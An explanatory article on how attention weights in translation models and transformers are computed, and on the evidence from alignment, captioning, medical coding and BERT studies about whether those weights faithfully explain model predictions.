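# Attention weights as explanations in transformers, and the limits of reading intent from them

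## How attention weights are computed

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes while it processes a text. It sets how much one position in the text draws on another. The weights for any one position add up to 1, so shading the words of a sentence by their weights produces a picture that appears to show what the network was looking at. People have read such pictures that way since 2014, and many have also taken them to show why a model gave its answer. Researchers disagree about whether the weights can support either reading, and much of the disagreement depends on what the arithmetic does and doesn't do.

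### One vector for a whole sentence

Attention came out of machine translation. Around 2014, neural translation systems usually joined two recurrent networks. A recurrent network goes through a sentence one word at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers called a vector, at each word. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one such network to turn the source sentence into a single vector, which was the same size however long the sentence was, and a second network to write the translation from that vector.

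Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. They trained a network of this kind to translate English into French, and its translations got much worse as the sentences got longer. One test sentence concerned a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the first part correctly but ended with French words meaning "based on his state of health".

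Their remedy was to keep one vector for each source word, and to have the network make a fresh mixture of those vectors every time it writes a word of the translation. They called the vectors annotations. Suppose the network is about to write word number i. Call the current hidden state of the writing network sᵢ₋₁, and call the annotation of source word number j hⱼ. The network first computes a score for each source word:

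eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

This is a very small neural network in its own right. W, U and v hold numbers that training sets, tanh squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1, and the result is a single number, higher when source position j is a better match for the word about to come. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax then turns them into shares:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

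The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. These αᵢⱼ are the attention weights. Last comes a weighted sum of the annotations:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The model computes the next French word from cᵢ, the hidden state and the previous French word. No one labels which French word corresponds to which English one. Training adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the model, and the only objective is to make correct translations more probable.

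For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised BLEU (a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, on a scale to 100) from 17.82 to 26.75 on 3,003 test sentences. The new network's performance did not decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. The drawback is that the network must compute a score for every pairing of a source word with a target word, which Bahdanau and colleagues considered acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words.

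Two recurrent networks produce each annotation, one processing the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left, and hⱼ joins their hidden states at word j. Each annotation therefore holds information about the whole sentence, with emphasis on the words near word j. A weight of 0.6 on the annotation of "man" applies to all of that information, and some of what the network uses may come from neighbouring words.

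### One head of a transformer

Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped recurrent networks and introduced the transformer, a translation model built almost entirely from attention. Today's large language models descend from it. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one hidden state for each. Each hidden state starts as a learned vector for the token plus some information about the token's position in the text. Attention then lets positions draw on other positions in the same text, whereas the 2014 network used it only to draw on the source sentence while writing the translation.

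The unit that does this is the attention head. A head multiplies every hidden state x by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain them as three roles that the same position can play. The query q represents the position that is currently gathering information. The key k represents a position as a candidate for comparison with that query. The value v is what a position passes on. Query and key together give the score:

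eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The dot in the middle is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives a large number when the vectors point in similar directions. The d underneath is the number of entries in a query, 64 in the original model, so the head divides by √64, or 8. It does this because a sum of many products tends to spread out more widely as d grows. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that widely spread scores push the softmax into a region where its output barely responds to small changes in the scores, which leaves very small gradients for training.

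From there the head does what the 2014 network did, applying the same softmax to the scores and then taking a weighted sum, this time of values:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A final learned matrix, the output projection W_O, maps the result back to the size of a hidden state (from 64 numbers to 512 in the original transformer). Most language models generate text from left to right, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. To enforce this, the head sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into weights of exactly zero.

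Transformer attention differs from the 2014 network in more than its scoring formula. The older network used the annotation hⱼ in both the score and the weighted sum. A transformer head uses a key in the score and a value in the sum, and produces them with separate matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information from one position to another, and points out that the choice of source position is completely separable from the choice of what to move.

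### An example with three words

In real models, value vectors have dozens of entries, often 64 or 128, but one entry is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose an attention head is computing its output for one position and can attend to three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 0.1, 2 and −1, respectively.

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
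| First | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Second | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 |
| Third | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.466 |

The head's output before the output projection is 0.466. The first word has by far the largest weight, although most of the output comes from the second word, whose value is larger.

The softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights, and a lead of one point always means a weight about 2.7 times as large. A word's weight therefore depends on the other words' scores as well as its own. Removing the first word and leaving everything else alone raises the weights of the other two to 0.731 and 0.269, because the weights must still add up to 1, and the output jumps to 1.193.

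### Many heads, stacked

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The original model had eight per layer. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head can produce only one average for each position, and they wanted the model to be able to gather different kinds of information from different places at once.

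Descriptions of the transformer usually have the layer join the outputs of its heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own output projection and adding up the results. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put the whole layer on one line, with h now standing for the head:

oᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ xⱼ W_V⁽ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ʰ⁾

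Each head computes its attention weights from hidden states that the network has first rescaled to a standard range, a step called normalisation. For each position, the weights within a head sum to 1. A layer with eight heads therefore has eight sets of weights for every position, and no single set for the layer as a whole.

The layer adds its result to the hidden state. Next, a feedforward network, a two-step network that works on each position separately, computes another vector and adds that too. The next layer starts from the new total. A token's hidden state is therefore its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, a running total that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by another matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities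 for the next token.

The transformer has far more attention weights to inspect than the 2014 network. That earlier network has one attention layer. Each French word gets a single set of weights over the English sentence, and the vector those weights produce goes directly into the choice of that word. The original transformer had 144 heads, with one group of eight in each of six source-side layers and two groups of eight in each of six translation-side layers. Later models have many more. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 28 layers of 16 heads for Google's small model Gemma-7B, a total of 448, and 32 layers of 32 for Mistral-7B, a total of 1,024. Among the larger models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64) and Mistral-Large has 8,448.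 For a text of 1,000 tokens, each left-to-right head computes about half a million weights, so the Llama model's 5,120 heads compute over 2.5 billion.

Heads in later layers also use the output of heads in earlier layers, which probably matters more than the number of heads. In Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head in an early layer might move information about the chicken into the hidden state of "it". If a head several layers up then gives most of its weight to "it" when updating "tired", information about the chicken reaches "tired", even if no head ever gave "chicken" noticeable weight when updating "tired". A transformer mixes information between words at every layer, whereas the 2014 annotations mixed neighbouring words only once, before attention began.

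Some current models have layers with no such weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven of the strongest models whose parameters anyone could download as of September 2026. In five of them, most layers combine the preceding text into a running state of fixed size, much as older recurrent networks did. These layers keep no separate entry for each past token, so they have no softmax weights to plot. Kimi K3, for instance, has three of these layers for every one that retrieves from individual tokens. All eleven models keep some means of retrieving from individual tokens, so they still have attention weights, but in a model like Kimi K3 those weights cover only part of the information that moves between positions.

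### Heatmaps, gradients and leave-one-out

An attention heatmap shades each input word by a score, usually its attention weight. Jurafsky and Martin print one for the chicken sentence, in which the model is processing "it" and the darkest words are "chicken" and "road". The 2014 translation paper printed its weights as greyscale grids, with a row for each French word and a column for each English word. Each grid contained every attention weight the network computed for that sentence. A transformer has many layers and heads, so whoever draws the heatmap has to pick a layer and a head or average over many, and different choices can produce quite different heatmaps.

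Researchers usually check an attention heatmap against one of two other measures of a word's importance. Both measure the word's effect on the output of the entire model, whereas an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the model's output changes when the numbers that represent one word change slightly and the other words stay the same. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every word, using the same kind of computation as training. Researchers commonly use the size of the rate as the word's score.

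A word's leave-one-out importance is how far the output moves when the model is run again without that word. If we treat the head in the three-word example as the entire model and keep the remaining scores unchanged, the importance is 0.727 for the first word, 0.497 for the second and 0.145 for the third.

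## Why attention weights came to be read as explanations

The habit of reading attention weights as explanations started with the paper that introduced them. The 2014 translation network uses the weights only as coefficients in a sum, but Bahdanau and colleagues also interpreted them. They called the small scoring network an "alignment model", a term from older translation systems, in which an alignment records which source word each word of the translation came from. They suggested treating the weight αᵢⱼ as the probability that French word i "is aligned to, or translated from" English word j. They also wrote that the weight "reflects the importance" of an annotation for the network's next hidden state and next word, and that the decoder, the network that writes the translation, "decides" which parts of the source sentence to pay attention to.

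These descriptions make different claims. An alignment is a fact about two sentences, because "homme" translates "man" whoever did the translating. Importance is a fact about the network, and means how much its output depends on a given annotation. "Decides" also suggests a choice, which may lead readers to ask why the network made it. The formulas guarantee only the weighted sum. In the three-word example above, the word with the largest weight supplied about a seventh of the output.

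The paper's evidence for the alignment reading was four greyscale grids. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal, since English and French put most words in the same order. Bright cells appear off the diagonal where the order differs. For example, the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", which reverses the words. When it wrote "zone", the largest weight fell on "Area", two words past where a word-by-word translation would be, then moved back one word at a time for "économique" and "européenne".

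Their other example was "the man", which became "l'homme". A conventional alignment ties "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But French has several words for "the" (le, la, les, l'), and a translator has to know the next noun to choose among them. The network spread its weight over both English words while writing "l'", and Bahdanau and colleagues thought this was how it chose the right article. That's plausible, but the grid can't establish it, because the annotation for "the" also carries information about neighbouring words and might have been enough by itself. Testing this would have required moving the weight off "man" and checking whether the article changed.

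The sample had four sentences. The researchers chose one arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown vocabulary. They judged the alignments by eye and did not score them against reference alignments.

### How "attention" replaced "search"

Bahdanau later described the origin of the name "attention" in an email to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in the online publication Turing Post. As an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, he had first tried moving a "cursor" through the source sentence in step with the translation. This worked but was inelegant, so he let the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He says the idea came partly from translation exercises at his middle school, in which pupils look back and forth between the two texts. He called the result RNNsearch (RNN stands for recurrent neural network), and the paper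 uses that name for the network. By his account, Bengio added the better name, attention, "to the conclusion in one of the final passes".

The published text supports part of this account. As Turing Post noticed, the word "attention" isn't in the conclusion, which still calls the model RNNsearch. The word occurs three times, all in one paragraph on the fourth page, where "reflects the importance" and "decides" also appear. Everywhere else the paper describes the mechanism as searching and aligning. A late addition would leave this pattern, so Bahdanau was probably right that the word was added late but wrong about where.

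Bengio told Turing Post that he knew of earlier vision networks that attended to parts of an image, but that translation made the idea compelling to him. He said human translators concentrate on one or a few source words at a time when deciding what to write next. He described the weights as a "total budget of attention" that the network can split across the sentence. So the name came from an analogy with people, before anyone had tested what the weights showed about the network. Readers who see the phrase "attention weight" already picture someone looking at something, usually for a reason.

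### Why the reading appeals

The name "attention" encouraged people to read the weights as explanations, and so did the fact that the weights for each position sum to 1, which makes them look like shares of responsibility. In English-to-French translation, for example, it is easy to take a weight of 0.6 on "man" to mean that "man" accounts for 60% of the French word.

Attention weights also require no extra computation, since the model already produces them when it runs, whereas leave-one-out needs an extra run for every word. Saving computation is still a motive for using them. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention could replace methods that alter the input many times and rerun the model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

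Attention weights are also easier to read than hidden states because each weight is attached to a word. A display that shades each word by its weight resembles a record of where a reader's eyes rested. If the darkest words are ones a person would have picked, it is easy to assume that the model picked them for the same reasons.

All of this makes the weights convenient, but it isn't evidence that they explain anything, since even an untrained network produces weights that sum to 1.

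Translation allowed an outside check on attention weights. Bilingual annotators can mark which source word each translated word comes from, and statistical programs can estimate the same links from large collections of translated text. If attention weights are alignments, they should agree with those links.

### Checking the weights against word alignments

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, made this comparison for six translation directions. They used recurrent translation systems with attention, built by the University of Edinburgh, and ran fast-align, a standard automatic aligner, on each source sentence and the system's own translation. They scored the agreement between attention and fast-align by the percentage of output words whose most attended source word was the one fast-align had chosen, and by the share of all attention that fell on the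 words fast-align had chosen.

| Direction | Most attended word agrees | Attention on fast-align's words |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Five of the six translation directions support the alignment reading fairly well, especially since fast-align itself makes mistakes. The exception is German to English. In the sentence that Koehn and Knowles printed, all the attention appeared to be off by one position, so a reader who trusted the heatmap would have paired the English words with the wrong German ones. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. They regarded the result as an outlier, but they had seen equally large divergences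 with other training data.

A network can translate well while attending to the wrong positions, partly because those positions are wrong only as labels. Neighbouring annotations overlap in content, so the one beside the correct position may still hold the information the network needs.

Timing may also matter. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that a model computes the weights for each step before it has chosen that step's word, which makes it hard to identify the word's source from those weights. *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022) describes the remedy as reading a word's alignment from the weights at the next step, when the word is known. This work was on transformers, however. The timing is also the same in every language, so it doesn't explain why the weights were misaligned in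 only one of Koehn and Knowles's six translation directions.

The language pair can't be the whole explanation either. Ghader and Monz (2017) also studied German to English in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* and found much better agreement. They compared two recurrent systems with different forms of attention on 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand, and took the most attended word as each system's alignment. The better system had an alignment error rate of 0.37, where 0 is perfect, and the simpler system had 0.60. GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, scored 0.31.

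The system with the better alignments also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 on these sentences against 23.85 for the other. But when Ghader and Monz sorted the better system's output by part of speech, they found that the results did not generally support the inference that attention helps a translation by finding the right source word. When the system produced a noun, on average 68% of its attention went to the source words that the annotators had linked to it, compared with 49% for verbs and 54% across all words. Yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. When attention differed from the alignment, predictions tended to be worse for nouns, but there was little connection for verbs.

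Much of the remaining attention went to words that a translator might well consult. For verbs, 16% of it fell on adverbs (including negation) and 9% each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. Koehn and Knowles had suggested that a network might attend to a verb's subject and object because they settle which sense of the verb is meant. Ghader and Monz concluded that the network needs this wider attention to translate verbs. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not remove the attention to subjects and objects to see whether verb translation got worse. Punctuation also received 14% of the remaining attention for verbs and 16% for nouns, which is harder to explain as helpful context.

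Ghader and Monz's milder conclusion, that attention captures some alignment along with other information, has lasted. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) reaches much the same view. Their conclusion also helps explain why several groups in that period got mixed results when they trained attention to imitate known alignments. One group saw large gains on online shopping text, which is full of product names, but little or no gain on other text. Ghader and Monz argue that copying alignments helps with nouns but makes the network lose useful information about verbs.

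In transformers, attention weights can align words poorly and still be informative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-to-English transformer and examined the layer whose attention gave the best alignments. In about 60% of that layer's errors, an English word was aligned with the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker in the German. This often happened with words the model could largely predict from the English it had already written, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and". The network had learned to give one of those end tokens a value vector close to zero, so attending to it added very little information from the German.

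Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore argue that this attention is a good guide to the model's behaviour, because it indicates how much each word depends on the source sentence. But they had to examine the value vectors to work that out, since from the heatmap alone, "gentlemen" would seem to have come from a full stop.

The alignment reading has since spread to speech, where developers use attention weights, for example, to work out when in a recording each word was spoken. Papi and colleagues tested the assumption behind this on models that transcribe and translate English and Italian speech. They masked parts of the audio at random, recorded how much the model's prediction of each word changed, and measured how well these changes correlated with the attention weights. They report that attention captured only about 50% of the relevance of the audio input.

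Papi and colleagues then repeated the test on the vectors that attention uses, which an earlier part of the model computes from the audio. The figure rose to between 52% and 75% at best. The improvement suggests that some of the mismatch arises before attention, as the model mixes information from different moments of the recording. Even with that source of error removed, the weights did not reflect a good part of what influenced the predictions.

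### Images, hospital records and grammar

By the time most of these tests appeared, researchers were already reading attention weights as explanations in tasks that had no alignments to check them against. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a network that writes captions for photographs. An image network first turns the photograph into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, and the caption network computes attention weights over the cells for every word it writes. Xu and colleagues described the network as learning to "fix its gaze" on objects and said plotting the weights reveals what the model "sees". They wrote that these maps agree very strongly with human intuition and add "an extra layer of interpretability".

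Xu and colleagues also used the attention maps to account for errors. They presented the map for the mistaken caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand", among others, as a way to get a sense of why the model had gone wrong. Explaining an error is a bigger claim than matching words to parts of an image. The bright patch in the map for "clock" can show which part of the photograph received the most weight, but not what about that part led the network to write "clock". A second version of the network, given the same photograph, wrote "donut".

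Some of the maps' resemblance to a wandering human gaze may also come from how Xu and colleagues designed the network and drew the maps. They enlarged each grid of weights sixteenfold and blurred it, and each cell's vector draws on a patch of the photograph that overlaps heavily with its neighbours'. In the version of the network that averages over cells, they added a training penalty that pushes the weights to cover the whole image evenly over the course of a caption. They also added a learned factor that scales the average up or down at each word, and noticed that with it the weights fell more on objects.

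Their other version picks a single cell at random for each word, with the attention weights as the probabilities, and uses only that cell's vector. Here "where the network looked" is close to literally true for that step. Most later models, including transformers, average the vectors instead.

In medicine, researchers began to claim explicitly that attention weights showed the reasons for a prediction. Hospitals label each patient's stay with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign these codes from the summary that doctors write when a patient leaves intensive care. The network computes a separate set of attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 codes. The team wanted a system that could explain why it had predicted a code, and proposed the most heavily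 weighted snippet of the summary as the explanation.

Unlike the captioning work, theirs included a human evaluation. For 100 predicted codes, a physician read snippets from four methods, without knowing which method produced each, and marked those that adequately explained the code. Each snippet was four words long, with five words of context on either side. Two of the rival methods were models trained on the same task. One was a network without attention, and the other was logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed score for each code. The third rival method used no trained model and searched the summary for the words most similar to the code's official description.

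| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". But the description search did about as well, and it can't explain the network's predictions because it doesn't use the network. The researchers helped the search somewhat by leaving out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no similar words. For one code, a type of aneurysm, attention and logistic regression selected the same passage, and the physician marked both as informative. The physician was judging whether the text justified the code, so these ratings don't show whether the network relied on that text.

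Even the ranking is uncertain. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) tried to reproduce the scores from the original annotations, but these no longer recorded which method had produced each snippet. It therefore retrained the models, assigned each snippet to the method that weighted it most highly, and got substantially different scores. Attention and the description search swapped places in the ranking, as did the other two methods.

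*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared attention with grammar, which could be checked. BERT is a transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words, and the version they studied has 144 attention heads. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because they take a weight to have a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. This definition is modest and close to the formula for attention.

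*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) tested how well each attention head identified grammatical relations between words. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention, ignoring the special markers that BERT adds to its input. The paper checked these predictions against grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text and compared the results with the best fixed rule for each relation, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

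Some heads tracked grammatical relations well, although no one had trained BERT on grammatical labels. One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the fixed rule. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. Each was the best of 144 heads at its task, so luck could explain a little of the success, but it could hardly explain a margin of more than 40 points. Another head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

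Other relations gave much weaker results. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed rule 70.2%. No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best one found the word that another depends on in 34.5% of cases, while always guessing the next word to the right scored 26.3%. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads, along with information about the words, it reached 77%. They did not claim that individual heads capture sentence structure in general. They also found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the markers that separate passages, an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks.

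The syntactic heads are probably the best case for reading attention weights as meaningful, since the pattern is specific, the comparison is independent and the simple rules do much worse. This evidence supports a claim about where certain heads reliably attend. But when BERT fills in a missing word correctly, the accuracy figures would be the same whether a head that links objects to verbs supplied the necessary information or it came through another head or an earlier layer.

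## Faithfulness, and why a design does not guarantee it

A physician can find a highlighted phrase convincing, and an attention head can link objects to their verbs, even if the network reaches its answer some other way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing how good an explanation looks with whether it is true of the model. The paper is a short opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP) from April 2020. It reports no experiment and has only one short passage on attention, but it is useful for reading heatmaps because it sets out what someone would have to show before calling one an explanation.

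### Convincing and accurate explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, some systems use a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, to justify each of a model's outputs. This training makes the justifications sound human, but does not ensure that they reflect what the model computed.

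Their main example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst-case scenario here. If it highlighted the defendant's previous convictions when the prediction depended on the defendant's address, the judge would probably accept it, and the defence would spend its time disputing the convictions. An implausible explanation, such as one that highlighted commas, would at least make the judge suspicious.

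When lenders in the United States refuse someone credit, they must give the main reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat this as a legal requirement of faithfulness, which a reason that merely sounds sensible would not meet.

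An explanation can help people use a model without containing any information about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that draws a heatmap over the input text. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People find the heatmaps with content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and they do better at the task the model is helping with. But the heatmaps don't show how the model reached its answer, because the system chooses at random which content words or punctuation marks to highlight.

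Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, and such a system would need some way to detect the model's errors. But they point out that any correlation between plausible explanations and correct outputs will improve people's performance. Attention heatmaps could easily show such a correlation. If a network's attention tends to scatter over punctuation when the input is unlike its training data, a messy heatmap would be a useful warning, whether or not the network relied on the highlighted words.

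Better performance by users isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude people's opinions of an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They exclude tests that rely on human labels too, because those labels record what the model should do, and a test of faithfulness has to work just as well when the model is wrong.

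By these rules, much of the early evidence for attention concerned plausibility. The physician in Mullenbach and colleagues' study rated snippets of text, and Xu and colleagues appealed to human intuition about their attention maps. The hand-made alignments that Ghader and Monz used record which words a bilingual person would link, so they are a good test of whether attention weights are alignments but a poor test of what the network relied on.

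The rule against human labels may be slightly too strict. Researchers can build a data set in which they know which part of the input carries the answer, then check whether an explanation method identifies that part. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, discusses such tests and warns that their results don't necessarily carry over to real data.

Many people who use explanations don't distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of all kinds of explanation methods. When asked how they had evaluated their explanations, 44.1% said they had compared them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

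### Rudin's case for interpretable models

One way to avoid the problem is to build a model that people can follow directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued for doing this whenever a model's decisions have serious consequences.

Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, no one would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones has reason to distrust it in every case.

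A model can closely match another model's outputs and still misdescribe how it computes them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data sets Rudin had worked with. A second model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions using race, and its users would wrongly conclude that the original predicted someone's re-arrest because they were black.

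Rudin's alternative is a model with a form simple enough to inspect, such as a short list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records of people in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
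- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list makes correct predictions and errors at rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on more than 130 factors and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin argues that when the data have meaningful features like these, simple models often lose little or no accuracy. Such a model also provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

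Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking that last argument at face value. Inherent interpretability, they write, is "merely a claim that needs to be verified" before anyone can trust it. Their brief example is attention. Some researchers had considered it inherently interpretable, but three 2019 papers, by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, had since cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation from an "inherently interpretable" model must pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model.

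Their warning is a much bigger problem for attention than for Rudin's rule list. The list includes every step, so it cannot misrepresent how the program reached its output, and anyone can verify it by applying it to a person's details and comparing the results. An attention heatmap shows only one step of many. A transformer's design guarantees that the heatmap is faithful when read literally, as showing that a given head in a given layer gave a certain share of its weight to a certain position. This reading is close to the definition Clark and colleagues had in mind when they called attention naturally interpretable. But whether the model answered as it did because of the word at that position depends on the values, the other heads and the later layers, which the heatmap does not show.

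Rudin also criticizes attention heatmaps. One figure in the paper shows attention maps for a single photograph of a dog, first as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and then for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Rudin concludes that knowing which part of an image a network attends to doesn't explain how the network uses it, and complains that researchers usually print the map only for the correct label, which hides the problem.

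Rudin also describes interpretability as a spectrum, from models that people can understand completely to models with only light constraints on their form. The further a model is from the transparent end, the more its interpretability needs the verification that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for, and a transformer with thousands of heads is far from that end.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Verifying faithfulness requires comparing an explanation with the model's reasoning process, but researchers had no agreed definition of that process, and different groups had invented different tests. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the tests by their underlying assumptions, of which they found three. They did not argue that these assumptions are true, and left that discussion for later work. All three have counterexamples, which affects how much a failed test proves.

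**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains models that make the same decisions differently. For attention, two networks with matching outputs but different heatmaps would be enough to show that the heatmaps are unfaithful.

Sorting programs are a counterexample to the model assumption. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both give the same output for every list. If each program logged the comparisons it made, the logs would differ, and both would be accurate. Under the model assumption, logging would still count as an unfaithful method. Similarly, two networks with equal predictions and different heatmaps may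 each have a faithful heatmap, because they may have computed the same answers in different ways. Rudin gives another example, in which a model uses race to imitate one that doesn't.

Half of the assumption is sound, however. If two models follow the same process, they will give the same outputs, so different outputs mean that the processes differ somewhere. This half supports Jacovi and Goldberg's other corollary, that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. This is easy to check when the explanation is itself a small model. A heatmap makes no decisions, but they mention Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. The result would be informative about the heatmap only if these people did better than people who saw only the input.

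The sound half also suggests a more informative comparison, between models that behave differently. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known test of saliency methods, which score parts of an input by their effect on the output. The researchers trained one network on handwritten digits with correct labels and another on the same digits with random labels, so the second could do no better than guess on new digits. For most of the methods, the two networks' saliency maps looked very similar, so the maps did not show what separated the working network from the one that could only guess. Later work found that such results depend on the combination of method, network and task, so a method that fails in one setting may not fail in others.

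**The prediction assumption** is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. For example, if replacing "film" with "movie" in a review barely changes a network's prediction, the heatmap should barely change either.

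Rudin's rule list violates this assumption. It predicts arrest for two men with four prior offences each, one aged 20 and the other 21. The first rule applies to the younger man, so the explanation is his age and sex, and he would get the same prediction with no prior offences. The older man does not meet the first two rules but meets the third, so the explanation is his prior offences. The inputs are nearly identical and the outputs are the same, but the explanations have nothing in common, even though each one describes exactly what the program did.

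A neural network has fewer sharp boundaries than a list of rules, so a heatmap that changes a lot while the output stays the same deserves a closer look. But the network could have computed the same answer in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that this kind of test is hard to apply to language. A researcher can brighten an image by a tiny amount, whereas the smallest change to a text is usually a different word.

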